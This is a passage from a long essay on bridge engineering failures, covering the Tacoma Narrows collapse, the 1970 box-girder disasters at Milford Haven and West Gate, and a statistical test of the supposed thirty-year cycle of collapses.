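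Moisseiff replaced the trusses with plate girders 8 feet deep. Three engineers reviewed his plans for the state in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses but had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff." They acknowledged that a bridge this narrow was unprecedented, yet thought the span could safely have been even longer. They cited the George Washington Bridge, "where no stiffening truss is used," as a striking demonstration that the girders could be shallow. Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, thought the design was probably sound but advised the state to consider widening the bridge. The state accepted Moisseiff's design unchanged, over Eldridge's objections.

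The three reviewers reasoned from the ratio between the bridge's own weight and the weight of its traffic, rather than simply assuming that what had worked in New York would work in Tacoma. This ratio was high at Tacoma, where the bridge's weight accounted for about six-sevenths of the stress in the cables. The ratio was a reasonable way to compare how bridges of different sizes would handle traffic, because a light bridge with few cars can have the same ratio as a heavy bridge with many. But it didn't account for wind, which is no weaker where there are fewer cars.

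### Warnings from other bridges

Other new suspension bridges were already moving in the wind. Brady reports that Sibly and Walker found examples ranging from slight undulations on the Golden Gate to potentially destructive movements on the Thousand Islands Bridge in upstate New York. David Steinman, who designed the Thousand Islands Bridge, fitted it with diagonal stays and rigid ties between the cables and the girders before it opened in 1938. He did the same on his Deer Isle Bridge in Maine, which opened in 1939. The extra parts cost less than $5,000. His partner, Holton Robinson, wrote in January 1939 that such movements could be "unpleasant for timid passengers" but did not mean a bridge was weak.

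Sibly and Walker argue that Moisseiff could have learned from these bridges before he designed Tacoma. The timing only partly supports them. The Golden Gate and Thousand Islands bridges were moving by the time the reviewers approved his plans, but the problems at Deer Isle and the Bronx-Whitestone mostly came to light afterward. Still, workers did not start on the deck at Tacoma until March 1940, which left more than a year for wind tests.

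The deck moved noticeably during construction, but Moisseiff assured the contractors that this was not a problem. David Glenn, a federal field engineer, refused to approve the finished bridge because he thought its design was faulty, but his superiors overruled him. Drivers soon came for the thrill of watching cars ahead disappear behind waves in the road, and the bridge became known as Galloping Gertie. When the state's bridge authority asked Moisseiff about the motion, he replied that he had seen smaller movements of the same kind on the Deer Isle and Bronx-Whitestone bridges.

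Even Eldridge, who had opposed the design, told a newspaper that the bouncing was harmless. He said the middle of the span could rise or fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so a bounce of 4 feet was well within its factor of safety. But he was comparing a slow movement, for which engineers had a good theory, with a fast one, for which they did not.

The authority did try to stop the motion. Workers installed hydraulic buffers at the towers and tied the girders to the main cables at mid-span. They also anchored the side spans to concrete blocks with cables, which snapped in the first windstorm. Steinman offered help, but the authority turned him down. Meanwhile Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, was testing a 54-foot model of the bridge. He suggested cutting holes in the girders or adding curved panels to streamline them. The authority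 chose the panels and had ordered the steel by early November.

### How the bridge fell

On the morning of November 7, the deck was rippling up and down about 38 times a minute, which Farquharson noted as abnormal. Shortly after 10 o'clock it suddenly began to twist. One half of the main span tilted left while the other tilted right, and then they reversed, about 12 times a minute. The roadway tilted by as much as 45 degrees. About an hour later the girders buckled, the cables holding up the deck started to break, and most of the main span fell into the water.

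The bridge twisted too slowly to fit a common explanation, repeated in many physics textbooks, that the wind pushed it in time with its natural rhythm, as a parent pushes a child on a swing. This effect, called resonance, requires an outside force that rises and falls at the right rate. A steady wind can produce such a force because swirls of air called vortices peel off alternately above and below an obstacle. But Green and Unruh point out in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* that in a wind of 42 miles per hour, these vortices would have formed about 60 times a minute, five times the rate at which the bridge was twisting.

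K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan, an engineer who spent much of his career studying wind and bridges, criticized the textbooks in 1991. Scanlan's *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002) describes the twisting as self-excited, meaning that the deck's own motion shaped the airflow so that it fed more energy into that motion. Similarly, a violin string's movement turns the steady pull of the bow into a vibration.

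A simple equation for the angle of twist, θ, shows when this becomes dangerous:

θ″ + (*b* − *a*)θ′ + *ω*²θ = 0

Here θ′ is the speed of twisting, θ″ is its acceleration and *ω* sets the natural frequency. The structure's damping, *b*, takes energy out of the motion, and the wind puts energy in at a rate that depends on *a*. Twists die away if *b* is larger than *a*, but if *a* is larger they grow exponentially, roughly as *e* to the power (*a* − *b*)*t*/2, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show. This growth requires only a fast enough wind, not gusts with any particular timing.

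Allan Larsen, whose work Green and Unruh build on, proposed a mechanism for how the energy gets in:

1. As the windward edge of the deck rises through the level position, air breaks away from the top of the solid girder and forms a vortex. Pressure inside a vortex is low, so it pulls that edge farther up.
2. The vortex drifts across the deck at about a quarter of the wind's speed.
3. Once past the middle, it pulls up the opposite edge. If the deck has started to swing back by then, this pull also adds to the motion.

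At 42 miles per hour, a vortex would have crossed the 39-foot deck in about 2.5 seconds, half the time the deck took to twist back and forth once. It would have passed the middle just as the deck began to swing back, and so would have added energy all the way across. In winds below about 20 miles per hour, by Larsen's figures, the vortices would instead have damped the twisting. Green and Unruh found that his model works less well at high wind speeds, so the calculation is approximate.

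It also leaves a puzzle, because the wind had been far above 20 miles per hour for hours before the deck began to twist. Federal investigators thought the trigger was a slipping cable band, the clamp that held the mid-span ties to the north cable. But *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) quotes the mathematician Joseph McKenna as writing that there is no consensus on what caused the sudden change. Researchers agree much more widely that the bridge was vulnerable because its deck was long, light, narrow and shallow.

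### The federal investigation

The federal government appointed Ammann, the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán and the engineer Glenn Woodruff to investigate the failure. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), included wind-tunnel measurements showing that damping became negative above a critical wind speed. STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, a sequel to Griggs's article, reprints their conclusions.

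They found that the bridge was well designed to resist all the static forces, including wind, that engineers usually considered, but that its flexibility had let the wind shake it apart. The usual tests of stiffness "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces." They doubted that more stays could have made up for such flexibility, and they saw some evidence that the streamlined panels would have made the twisting worse.

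Ammann had a stake in accepted practice because he had helped to set it, and his own Bronx-Whitestone Bridge had similar girders. But the finding fits the other evidence. Designers had given up stiffness that protected bridges against a danger they no longer calculated. Tacoma's factor of safety was still adequate by the measures engineers then used, so someone who checked only those numbers would not have seen any margin disappear.

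Engineers had once known about this danger. WSDOT counts ten suspension bridges that wind destroyed or seriously damaged between 1818 and 1889, but by the 1930s leading designers attributed the old failures to heavy traffic and poor workmanship. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed the history and wrote that the motions at Tacoma "were not new—they had simply been forgotten." Ammann and the other investigators explained it slightly differently, saying that engineers had not realized that forces which wrecked short, light bridges could affect one as big as Tacoma.

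Roebling's remedy of stiff, heavy decks may itself have helped engineers forget the danger from wind. It had worked so well that, as Sibly and Walker put it, aerodynamic failure had come to seem "very remote."

### Cost, traffic, taste and success

The bridge was so narrow because traffic surveys found too little traffic to justify more than two lanes. Eldridge's conventional design was also 39 feet wide. The state gave up his deep trusses because of their cost. Griggs quotes him as calling the people who controlled the money the project's "whip-crackers."

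Engineers also found slender bridges beautiful. Moisseiff wanted engineers to "search for the graceful and elegant," according to WSDOT, and called Tacoma the most beautiful bridge in the world. Petroski told HistoryNet that the George Washington Bridge had made engineers want to build bridges that looked "like ribbons of steel." They would have had this reason to favor a slender bridge even without the profession's run of successes.

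Past success helped make the slender bridge look safe. The evidence for this is unusually direct, because the reviewers cited the George Washington Bridge in writing before construction began. They also trusted Moisseiff because of his career, although he had only been a consultant on earlier great bridges, never the main designer. The federal investigators later concluded that the agencies paying for the bridge had been "entirely justified" in relying on the consultants' experience and reputation.

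But the reviewers relied at least as much on deflection theory and might have approved the design on that basis alone. Without the pressure to save money, the state would probably have built Eldridge's version. One senior structural engineer told WSDOT that that version would "without a doubt" have been stable in the winds that destroyed Moisseiff's.

Cost was therefore probably the main reason for the cut at Tacoma, and past success was a large part of why so few people resisted it. This is closer to Rasmussen's account than to Petroski's, but Petroski's fits the profession as a whole better. In *The Design Climate for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, he attributes the Bronx-Whitestone to the same habit of extrapolating from success, and the savings at Tacoma cannot explain the design of a bridge in New York.

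### Stiffer decks and wind tunnels

The replacement bridge at Tacoma opened in October 1950 with open trusses 33 feet deep. It was about 20 feet wider than the first bridge, with grates in the roadway to let air through and hydraulic dampers at the towers. Its designers relied more on stiffness and openings than on weight. The new bridge weighed almost 3,000 pounds more per foot than the first, but was still less than a third as heavy per foot as the George Washington Bridge.

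Research on wind expanded too. The federal government's roads commissioner set up an advisory board on suspension bridges in 1942, according to University of Washington Libraries' *Advisory Board on the Investigation of Suspension Bridges reports*. Engineers began to test a model of a slice of each proposed deck on springs in a wind tunnel, giving it a small twist and measuring whether the motion died away or grew at each wind speed. From 1971 Scanlan and a student, John Tomko, turned such measurements into coefficients that let engineers predict how a whole bridge would behave. The United States now requires a wind-tunnel study of the preliminary design for any bridge built with federal money.

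These tests showed that other bridges had less margin than their records suggested. A model section of the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly unstable in twisting when engineers put it in a wind tunnel in the 1950s. Engineers added extra horizontal bracing to the bridge around 1955, but Scanlan still considered its stability only marginally acceptable almost half a century later.

Scanlan knew of no comparable wind disaster between 1940 and 2002, and credited the new methods for this. He also warned that air does not flow around a small model exactly as it does around a real bridge. Engineers usually assume the difference does not matter for decks with sharp edges, but he thought they had mostly not verified this.

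Of six slender American suspension bridges built with plate girders in the 1930s, only Tacoma fell, though some of the others needed many repairs. In 1942 a storm with winds of up to 80 miles per hour sent 12-foot waves along the deck of the Deer Isle Bridge and snapped a quarter of its stays. Steinman added more stays, but the bridge kept moving. In 1993, after wind-tunnel tests, engineers steadied it with streamlined panels along its edges.

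*History and Aesthetics of the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge* treats the bridge's four major retrofits as a record of what engineers knew at each date. In 1946 engineers added trusses above the girders. In the retrofit that began in 2003, after years of wind tests on models, they removed the trusses and planned a lighter steel deck. The two changes were to cut the suspended weight by a quarter.

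## The steel box-girder collapses of 1970

After Tacoma, American engineers stiffened their suspension bridges, while many in Europe turned to box girders. A box girder is a hollow beam of steel plates, with wide flanges at the top and bottom and upright plates, called webs, between them. The top flange often doubles as the road deck. A closed box resists twisting much better than a shallow open deck. Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* suggests that lingering nervousness about Tacoma helped make box girders popular. It also counts five that failed during construction between 1969 and 1973, killing 56 people. Sibly and Walker's series of dates ends with these failures.

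The box girder was more than a century old by 1970. According to Lally's *Steel Box Girder Bridges* (1973), Stephenson's Britannia Bridge was the first metal box girder, but it used so much iron that engineers dropped the type for a hundred years. After the Second World War, German engineers had many bridges to replace and little steel. To save metal, they used thin decks with ribs, called stiffeners, welded underneath, and they soon combined these decks with box girders. In the 1960s, designers in Britain and elsewhere used wide, shallow boxes for longer and longer spans.

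### How thin plates buckle

If you press on the ends of a plastic ruler, it bows long before the plastic crushes. A thin steel plate under compression also buckles, though it forms waves instead of a single bow. A flat plate with stiffeners along both sides buckles at a stress of about

3.6*E*(*t*/*b*)²

where *E* measures the stiffness of steel (about 30 million pounds per square inch), *t* is the plate's thickness and *b* is the distance between the stiffeners. A plate 0.4 inches thick with stiffeners 24 inches apart buckles at 30,000 pounds per square inch. At twice the thickness the figure is 120,000, but ordinary bridge steel yields, or permanently deforms, at 50,000 or less, so the thicker plate would yield before it buckled.

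The formula assumes a perfectly flat plate with no stress in it before loading. Real plates have small dents, and welding adds stress. A weld shrinks as it cools while the cold steel around it resists, which leaves the weld stretched and the rest of the plate squeezed. Any load then deepens the dents, by a factor of roughly

1 / (1 − stress ÷ buckling stress)

The table applies this to both plates, assuming that traffic and the bridge's own weight cause a stress of 20,000 pounds per square inch and that welding has locked in another 5,000.

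| | 0.4-inch plate | 0.8-inch plate |
|---|---|---|
| Buckling stress (lb per sq in) | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Growth of a dent under load | 3 times | 1.2 times |
| Growth with welding stress as well | 6 times | 1.3 times |

A deeper dent bends the plate more, which adds stress on one face and makes the steel yield sooner. So a dent that a welder could safely ignore in the thick plate may determine the strength of the thin one. The formula somewhat overstates how much the dent grows, because the steel running across a plate helps restrain a bulge. But Lally notes that this reserve is limited in the flanges of box girders, and that dents and locked-in stresses markedly affect their strength.

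Designers in the 1960s mostly relied on a theory of flat plates. The review *Box Girder Bridges* later concluded that nobody could predict or control the exact shape of very large thin plates during construction, and that calculations for flat plates were not a reliable guide. At a London conference in March 1971, the engineer Massonnet argued from tests that stiffeners needed four to five times the stiffness that the theory required.

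### Milford Haven

The first of these failures happened in Vienna in November 1969 and killed nobody. Builders joined the two halves of a bridge over the Danube on a warm afternoon, and as the steel cooled that evening, it shrank and buckled in three places. The bridge stayed up, and repairs added only 3.5% to its cost. Lally says the episode nevertheless raised doubts in Europe and Britain about the theory of plate buckling.

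The London firm Freeman Fox and Partners designed a box-girder bridge at Milford Haven in Wales, now called the Cleddau Bridge. Its builders extended a span by adding box sections one at a time to its unsupported end. On June 2, 1970, when the span reached about 200 feet beyond its pier, a 150-tonne section fell on the village below, killing four workers and injuring five, as BBC News' *Cleddau Bridge disaster* reports.

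The bridge failed at a diaphragm, an upright plate across the inside of the box that passed the bridge's weight down to the pier. *Milford Haven Bridge*, from Grace's Guide, describes a later simulation by aircraft engineers, which suggested that the load on the diaphragms could have been twice the load needed to buckle them. *Structural design failures*, from Engineer-it, reports that neither the designers' analysis nor the code of practice covered this behavior. Freeman Fox called the collapse a once-in-a-lifetime occurrence.

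### West Gate

Freeman Fox was also designing the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne. The contractor built each 367-foot side span as two half-width boxes, lifted them about 165 feet and joined them in the air. This halved the weight of each lift, but it left the top flange of each half with a free edge, about 10 feet from the nearest web. The flange's stiffeners were weak at the joints. Every 52 feet there was a gap of about a foot between one length of stiffener and the next, and only a smaller plate, bolted off-center, connected them.

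On the east side of the river, the free edge of one half buckled by 15 inches as soon as workers lifted it off its supports. The engineers could have lowered it and repaired it on the ground, but they decided to keep lifting and fix it at the top. There they successfully repaired it by removing bolts from a joint across the flange, letting the loosened plates slide over each other until the buckle flattened, and bolting the plates together again.

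On the west side they added bracing, and the halves went up without buckling. But one half sat about 4.5 inches higher than the other, too much for the jacks to correct. John Holland, an Australian company that had taken over construction, put about 50 tons of concrete blocks, which engineers call kentledge, on the higher half. The gap closed, but the flange buckled. Jack Hindshaw, Freeman Fox's resident engineer, wrote in his diary, "Obvious overstress due to concrete kentledge."

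The span stood like this for about a month. On the morning of October 15, 1970, workers began removing bolts, as they had on the east side. This time the buckle was larger and the concrete was still in place. Each bolt they removed left less steel to carry the compression. After they had removed 37, by Engineers Ireland's count, the remaining bolts sheared and the span fell. Hindshaw, who had come up to look at the problem and was wondering aloud whether to get the men off, was among the 35 people killed.

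### What the Australian inquiry found

A royal commission agreed that removing the bolts had set off the collapse, but called it "entirely misleading" to blame that alone (quoted by Hitchings in a book on the bridge). The commission's main finding was that Freeman Fox had failed to take proper care over the design. The safety margins were inadequate during construction and would have been inadequate in the finished bridge too.

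Charrett (2009) explains how this happened in *Contractual lessons from construction failures*. Freeman Fox had no effective system for checking its own work, and many arithmetic and engineering mistakes went unnoticed until the inquiry. The firm approved the contractor's construction calculations without checking them. It also never handed over its own design calculations, which the contractor needed to determine whether the bridge could withstand being built in halves.

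The commissioners also criticized the Lower Yarra Crossing Authority, the private company that had commissioned the bridge, for constant pressure to finish on time. Its chairman denied having made "quick and ill-considered decisions," Papers Past reports. The commission did not think cost had played a part. Sarah Gregson and Elizabeth Humphrys, who reread the hearing transcripts for a chapter in Sheldon, Gregson and colleagues' *The Regulation and Management of Workplace Health and Safety* (2021), make a good case that it did, because delay was expensive. The authority was paying high interest on its loans, and the original steel contractor faced heavy penalties for finishing late. They also reject the commission's view that the unions shared the blame because strikes had slowed the work. Most of the 21 stoppages the commission listed concerned health and safety.

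There were plenty of warnings. After Milford Haven, Hindshaw persuaded worried workers to return by staking his reputation on the bridge. A consulting engineer admitted at the hearings that starting to stiffen the bridge after such assurances would have been "embarrassing." The designers did recommend another 160 tons of steel, which the commission considered necessary but insufficient. The authority asked for an independent check of the design, but the consultants gave the job to an associated firm. Even that firm's interim report warned in September of probable overstress. A Freeman Fox engineer told the commission he knew of an order to stop work, but work on the west side had continued. Some engineers joked about throwing a bag over the buckle so that the authority's general manager would not see it.

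### The Merrison committee

Three weeks after the West Gate collapse, the British government announced a committee, chaired by the physicist Alec Merrison, to examine the design and construction of large box girders. According to Lally, the committee concluded that engineers knew enough to design such bridges with confidence but lacked adequate guidance on how to apply that knowledge. It judged the guidance inadequate because the accepted checks had failed to expose a structure that could not carry its specified loads.

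The "yes" was perhaps generous, since Massonnet and others thought the usual theory was far off. The "no" is easier to support. *Strength of Steel Box-Girder Bridges* (Dowling, 1975) explains that many procedures for plate girders did not apply directly to box girders, which use thin stiffened plates much more widely.

The committee's new rules made designers allow for dents and for measured welding stresses, and did not let them count on the extra strength that a stiffened plate may have after it starts to buckle. The rules also covered workmanship, since a calculation that allows for a dent of a certain depth is useful only if the fabricator keeps dents within that depth. At a conference in 1973, the German engineers Leonhardt and Hommel proposed limiting dents to 1/300 of the distance between stiffeners, or 0.08 inches for stiffeners 24 inches apart, but they wanted many more measurements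 of real bridges before such a limit became official.

The committee also recommended changes in procedure:

- Engineers independent of the designer should check the permanent design.
- Independent engineers should check the construction method too, and should be able to veto it.
- Contracts should divide responsibility clearly between the designer and the contractor.
- Both should have enough qualified supervisors on site.

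The government restricted traffic on existing box-girder bridges until engineers had reassessed them, although the minister described the danger as "very slight," according to Hansard (1971), the record of Parliament. Charrett reports that 32 of 51 highway bridges in service in England needed strengthening, as did 28 of 37 that had not opened. In all but two exceptional cases, the strengthening increased the amount of steel by at most 12.5%. According to Hansard (1972), 19 bridges still had traffic restrictions at the end of 1972. By then a member of Parliament had asked what would be left of the box girder's advantages in weight and price.

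### Success, haste or missing rules

Sibly and Walker saw dents and welding stresses as further examples of minor factors that became critical as a design developed. They thought engineers had gradually forgotten the limits of their methods until a designer, in words Brady quotes, "simply extended the design method once too often."

This fits the mechanics and the Merrison committee's criticism of the rules, but it explains less about motive. At the Dee and Tacoma bridges, people who approved the design cited earlier bridges as a reason. The closest evidence of such reasoning at West Gate is the testimony of its designer, Gilbert Roberts, who complained of an "atmosphere of caution" after Milford Haven and said that too much caution "sets back the practice." He also told the commission that codes for bridge design were "not necessary." His testimony shows great confidence but doesn't establish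 where it came from.

West Gate resembles the Tay Bridge more than Tacoma on the first of the four questions, whether anyone cut a margin. Its margin was too small from the start, partly because of plain mistakes. Missing rules best explain the collapse at Milford Haven, where the designers did not foresee how the diaphragm would behave. The West Gate collapse had more to do with haste and poor site practice, since better rules would not have corrected bad arithmetic or stopped anyone from removing bolts from a loaded span.

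Past success did make people less cautious in a few ways. Charrett thinks that confidence in such an eminent firm discouraged others from questioning its decisions, much as Cooper's reputation had at Quebec. The engineers on the west span also repeated a dangerous repair that had worked once, under a lighter load.

The German record is an even better example of how little success can prove. German box girders had seemed free of the problems found elsewhere, and engineers in other countries were studying German methods. Then, in November 1971, a half-built bridge over the Rhine at Koblenz buckled and fell, killing 12 or 13 people. It gave way partway along the unsupported span, at a point that would have undergone almost no bending in the finished bridge. According to Engineers Ireland, it is assumed that the designers used the fewest stiffeners there for that reason. A bridge that has carried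 traffic for years provides no evidence about loads like these, which exist only during construction.

Even for ordinary traffic, a bridge's service record was a poor guide to its safety margin. All 51 English bridges in service were standing, yet nearly two-thirds fell short of the new rules. Lally considered the rules conservative, so many of the bridges that fell short would probably have survived without strengthening.

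### Whether the remedies lasted

According to *Design Modifications to West Gate Bridge, Melbourne*, the Melbourne authority kept the bridge's overall shape but replaced the planned deck with a lighter, stronger one and strengthened the rest to meet German and Merrison requirements. The bridge opened in 1978 and now carries more than 205,000 vehicles a day.

Rules for box girders improved but remained incomplete. In a thesis on West Gate, Burton (2007) found that codes still gave too little guidance on wide boxes with a single compartment, and warned again that engineers could not extrapolate from rules for smaller bridges.

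Fifty years after the collapses, Ian Firth, a bridge engineer and former president of Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, reported in *Learning from history* that modern codes incorporate the technical lessons and that British bridge engineers still use the system of independent checks. The checks have lasted this long even though they add to the cost of every project, which is evidence against the idea that success always erodes safeguards. Charrett is less hopeful about the committee's advice to give contractors enough time, because clients now often want work to start before the design is complete.

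Independent checking has also not spread as far as Firth would like. After a wall collapsed at an Edinburgh primary school in 2016 and a footbridge fell at Florida International University in 2018, investigators of both failures called for independent scrutiny of designs and their construction. The Merrison committee had recommended this for bridges more than forty years earlier.

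## Is there a thirty-year cycle of bridge failures?

Paul Sibly's 1977 doctoral thesis at the University of London, *The Prediction of Structural Failures*, examined failures that happen when engineers stretch an established method to fit a new situation. He studied the collapses of four types of large metal bridge, at the Dee, the Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows, and in his concluding remarks he added the box girder at Milford Haven. He and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, then pointed out in a paper that these failures had occurred about thirty years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970.

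If the thirty-year spacing is a real pattern, success wears down safety margins at a fairly steady rate, and engineers can tell roughly when the next disaster is due. Even if the spacing is a coincidence, the five collapses may have had a common cause, but their dates won't help engineers prevent a sixth.

### Generations of engineers

Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents, as Brady reports, and drew from them their conclusion that minor factors become critical as bridges grow.

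They were much less sure about the dates, which they offered as "a point for discussion." They accepted that the interval might be a coincidence, but wondered whether thirty years was long enough for a "communication gap" to open between one generation of engineers and the next.

Petroski made this idea more definite in an interview that a blog reprinted in 2015. He says that an engineer's career lasts about thirty years, so experienced engineers leave as a new generation arrives, and many organizations have no formal way to pass on what the older engineers know. The newcomers have just learned the latest methods and may not listen anyway. They become "cocky" if they see no failures of their own.

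The individual cases don't support the idea of generational forgetting very well. Engineers retire every year, so the memory of a disaster should fade gradually and the next failure should come at irregular intervals. The people in charge were also in their late sixties when their bridges fell. Cooper was 68 at the time of the Quebec Bridge collapse, and Moisseiff was 67 at the time of the Tacoma one. Moisseiff was already designing bridges in New York when the Quebec Bridge fell, so he belonged to the generation that should have remembered it.

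Remembering Quebec would not have helped him much, though, because it was a different type of bridge and failed in a different way. Tacoma's designers had forgotten what the failures of nineteenth-century suspension bridges had shown about wind, and the last of those failures was in 1889, 51 years before Tacoma fell. Designers also don't seem to take a standard thirty years to go from caution to overconfidence with a type of bridge. It took 17 years with cantilevers, from the Forth Bridge to Quebec, and 57 with suspension bridges, from Brooklyn to Tacoma.

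Petroski admits that the regularity lacks a good explanation. In American Scientist, he compares it to the literary scholar Franco Moretti's finding that types of novel rise and fall over about thirty years. Moretti could not explain why the interval was so regular either.

### How surprising are the dates?

The gaps between the five dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. The rough test that follows does not come from Sibly and Walker or from Petroski.

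Hold the first and last dates fixed, 123 years apart, and let the three in between fall at random. If every gap must be at least 28 years, the four gaps use up 112 of the 123 years, which leaves only 11 years of slack. The chance of this is

(1 − 112/123)³

or about 1 in 1,400. At face value, that is strong evidence for a cycle.

But the calculation treats these five as the only collapses that could have been in the series. Sibly and Walker picked them from a larger number, and anyone with enough collapses to choose from can find a thirty-year chain in random dates. Suppose that *n* eligible collapses fell at random over the 123 years, so that any six-year window contains 6*n*/123 of them on average. Starting from the Dee, a chain like the real one needs a collapse 28 to 33 years later, which is a window of six calendar years. It then needs another 28 to 33 years after that one, and so on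 for four steps. The expected number of such chains is about

(6*n*/123)⁴

The table also gives the result for gaps of 25 to 35 years, a window of eleven.

| Eligible collapses | Expected chains, gaps of 28–33 years | Expected chains, gaps of 25–35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 3.2 |

The chance of finding at least one chain is no higher than the expected number of chains, and is usually lower because chains can share collapses. The wider range is arguably fairer, since nobody chose 28 to 33 years before looking at the dates, and a gap of 26 or 35 years would also have counted as "about thirty." Even the wider range doesn't account for the twenty-year or forty-year cycle that somebody might have noticed instead. A thirty-year pattern would therefore be unremarkable with 15 eligible collapses, but hard to dismiss with only five.

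### The collapses left out

Bridges collapse far more often than once in thirty years. Fish (2025), in *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt*, puts the number of people killed in bridge collapses since the turn of the century at well over 1,200. Scheer's *Failed Bridges* (2010) covers at least 440 failures, and Bridge Forum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists well over a hundred road bridges alone. Many clearly don't belong in the series, because a flood, a ship or an earthquake destroyed them. Others are harder to exclude:

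| Bridge | Year | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angers, France | 1850 | 226 | Suspension bridge fell under marching soldiers |
| Ashtabula, Ohio | 1876 | 92 | Iron truss broke under a train, possibly from fatigue |
| Münchenstein, Switzerland | 1891 | 71 | Iron truss gave way under a crowded train |
| Hasselt, Belgium | 1938 | 0 | New welded steel bridge cracked apart |
| Sandö, Sweden | 1939 | 18 | Concrete arch fell during construction |
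| Second Narrows, Vancouver | 1958 | 19 | Steel cantilever fell during construction |
| Silver Bridge, Ohio River | 1967 | 46 | Cracked link brought down a suspension bridge |

If all seven belong, there were 12 eligible collapses, and the expected number of chains is 0.12 for the narrow range of gaps and 1.3 for the wide one.

Sibly's rule would remove some of them. He considered only metal bridges, which excludes the concrete bridge at Sandö, although the theory doesn't explain why overconfidence should recur on a schedule among designers in steel but not in concrete. Hasselt is probably the best candidate for inclusion, because welding had made steel structures liable to crack suddenly. Petroski's *Patterns of Failure*, a 2006 article for the magazine of the American Institute of Steel Construction, likewise notes that welded ships of the Second World War broke up in conditions that would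 not have threatened riveted ones.

A strict rule would also exclude the Tay Bridge, which had neither record spans nor a new failure mode. That would leave a 60-year gap in the cycle. But a rule loose enough to include the Tay would probably also include the Ashtabula bridge, which fell three years earlier.

Fish, a British bridge engineer, chose different historical case studies. He included the Dee, the Tay, Tacoma and both 1970 box-girder failures, but he added the Silver Bridge and two collapses from the 1980s and left out Quebec. He was looking for useful lessons rather than testing for a cycle, but the failures he chose don't follow a thirty-year pattern.

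Age might provide a more objective rule. All five of Sibly and Walker's failures happened during construction or within two years of opening. This is unusual, since in a set of 503 bridge failures described in Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail*, the average age at failure was 52.5 years and only eight bridges fell during construction. When a bridge fails so young, the cause is most likely its design or construction rather than decay. Counting only new bridges would keep Hasselt, Sandö and Second Narrows and drop the other four in the table. With eight eligible collapses, the expected number of chains is 0.02 for the narrow range and 0.26 for the wide one, so the dates would remain somewhat surprising. However, a search of the full catalogues would probably find more young bridges, and each one would make the pattern less surprising.

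### A forecast for the year 2000

All five failures had happened before Sibly and Walker wrote about them, so the failures could suggest a cycle but not test it. In 1993, Petroski made a forecast that could test it. According to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, he predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge would fail catastrophically somewhere in the world in or around 2000.

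In a cable-stayed bridge, cables run straight from the towers to the deck. European engineers developed the modern type after the Second World War for spans of up to 1,200 feet. Spans passed 1,500 feet in the 1980s and were approaching 3,000 in the 1990s. Some of the cables had begun to shake in the wind, especially in the rain, when water running down a cable changes how air flows around it. On China's Dong Ting Lake Bridge, the cables swung from side to side by as much as 4 feet. Petroski saw a close resemblance to suspension bridges before the Tacoma Narrows collapse.

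No completed cable-stayed bridge suffered such a collapse around 2000. One reason may be that engineers took the warnings seriously. They put spiral ridges on the cables to break up the water, tied cables together and added dampers. At Dong Ting, they tested a damper on one cable, which stayed almost still while its neighbors swayed, and then fitted dampers to the others. Petroski worried in 2004 that these repairs were giving engineers confidence without a full understanding of the aerodynamics. His worry was reasonable, since ties and buffers had not saved the Tacoma bridge, which lasted only four months. But many cable-stayed bridges with dampers have now stood for more than twenty years.

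### The footbridges that swayed

Petroski instead counted two footbridges as failures, although neither fell. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris closed on its opening day in 1999 after swaying by about 2 centimeters, even though 150 people had danced on it beforehand as a test. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in June 2000 and reopened in February 2002 with dampers.

People walking across a bridge push it down with each step and also slightly sideways, alternating between left and right. In the usual explanation, which Petroski gave, once the deck began to move, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, and this made it move more.

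Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that walkers don't need to be in step to make a bridge sway. The more a person's standing leg leans, the harder it pushes sideways. If two people put down opposite feet at the same moment, their sideways pushes can cancel. But if the deck then slides to the left, one leg becomes more upright and the other leans further, so the pushes no longer cancel. On average, the difference between them acts in the direction the deck is already moving.

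On average, then, each walker takes away a little of the bridge's damping. If the bridge's own damping is *c* and each walker removes *s*, the damping with *N* people on the bridge is

*c* − *Ns*

and the swaying grows once *N* is larger than *c*/*s*. This is the same condition as at Tacoma, except that the crowd supplies the energy instead of the wind.

This theory would explain why a bridge can feel steady until the crowd reaches a certain size, and why dampers, which increase *c*, solve the problem. It also fits measurements from the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, which swayed under crowds leaving a hot-air balloon festival. Instruments recorded two kinds of sideways motion at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. The most definitive study of any bridge estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the deck.

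Researchers still describe the cause in both ways. An earlier model, in *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016), suggested that large swaying required people to lock into step, but that something else might start it. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations* (2025) still attributes the Millennium Bridge's swaying to people locking into step. Belykh and colleagues have the better evidence on how the motion starts.

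On either account, the footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's mechanism well. A walker's sideways push is about a tenth as strong as the downward one, so designers had safely ignored it until they built long, light and flexible bridges on which it became decisive.

Bridges that swayed under crowds fit the thirty-year timing less well. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 that crowds have set swaying sideways. A German footbridge swayed in 1972 with 300 to 400 people on it, only two years after the West Gate Bridge collapsed. The Auckland Harbour Bridge swayed during a demonstration in 1975, and a cable-stayed footbridge in Japan had done the same by 1993. The year 2000 stands out mainly because the Millennium Bridge was famous.

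Petroski's prediction was right about the date but wrong about the type of bridge and the outcome. He seems to have had some doubts himself. In *Patterns of Failure* he wrote only that the closure in London "could be interpreted as a major bridge failure," and added that the real failure might come later than predicted.

### Minneapolis

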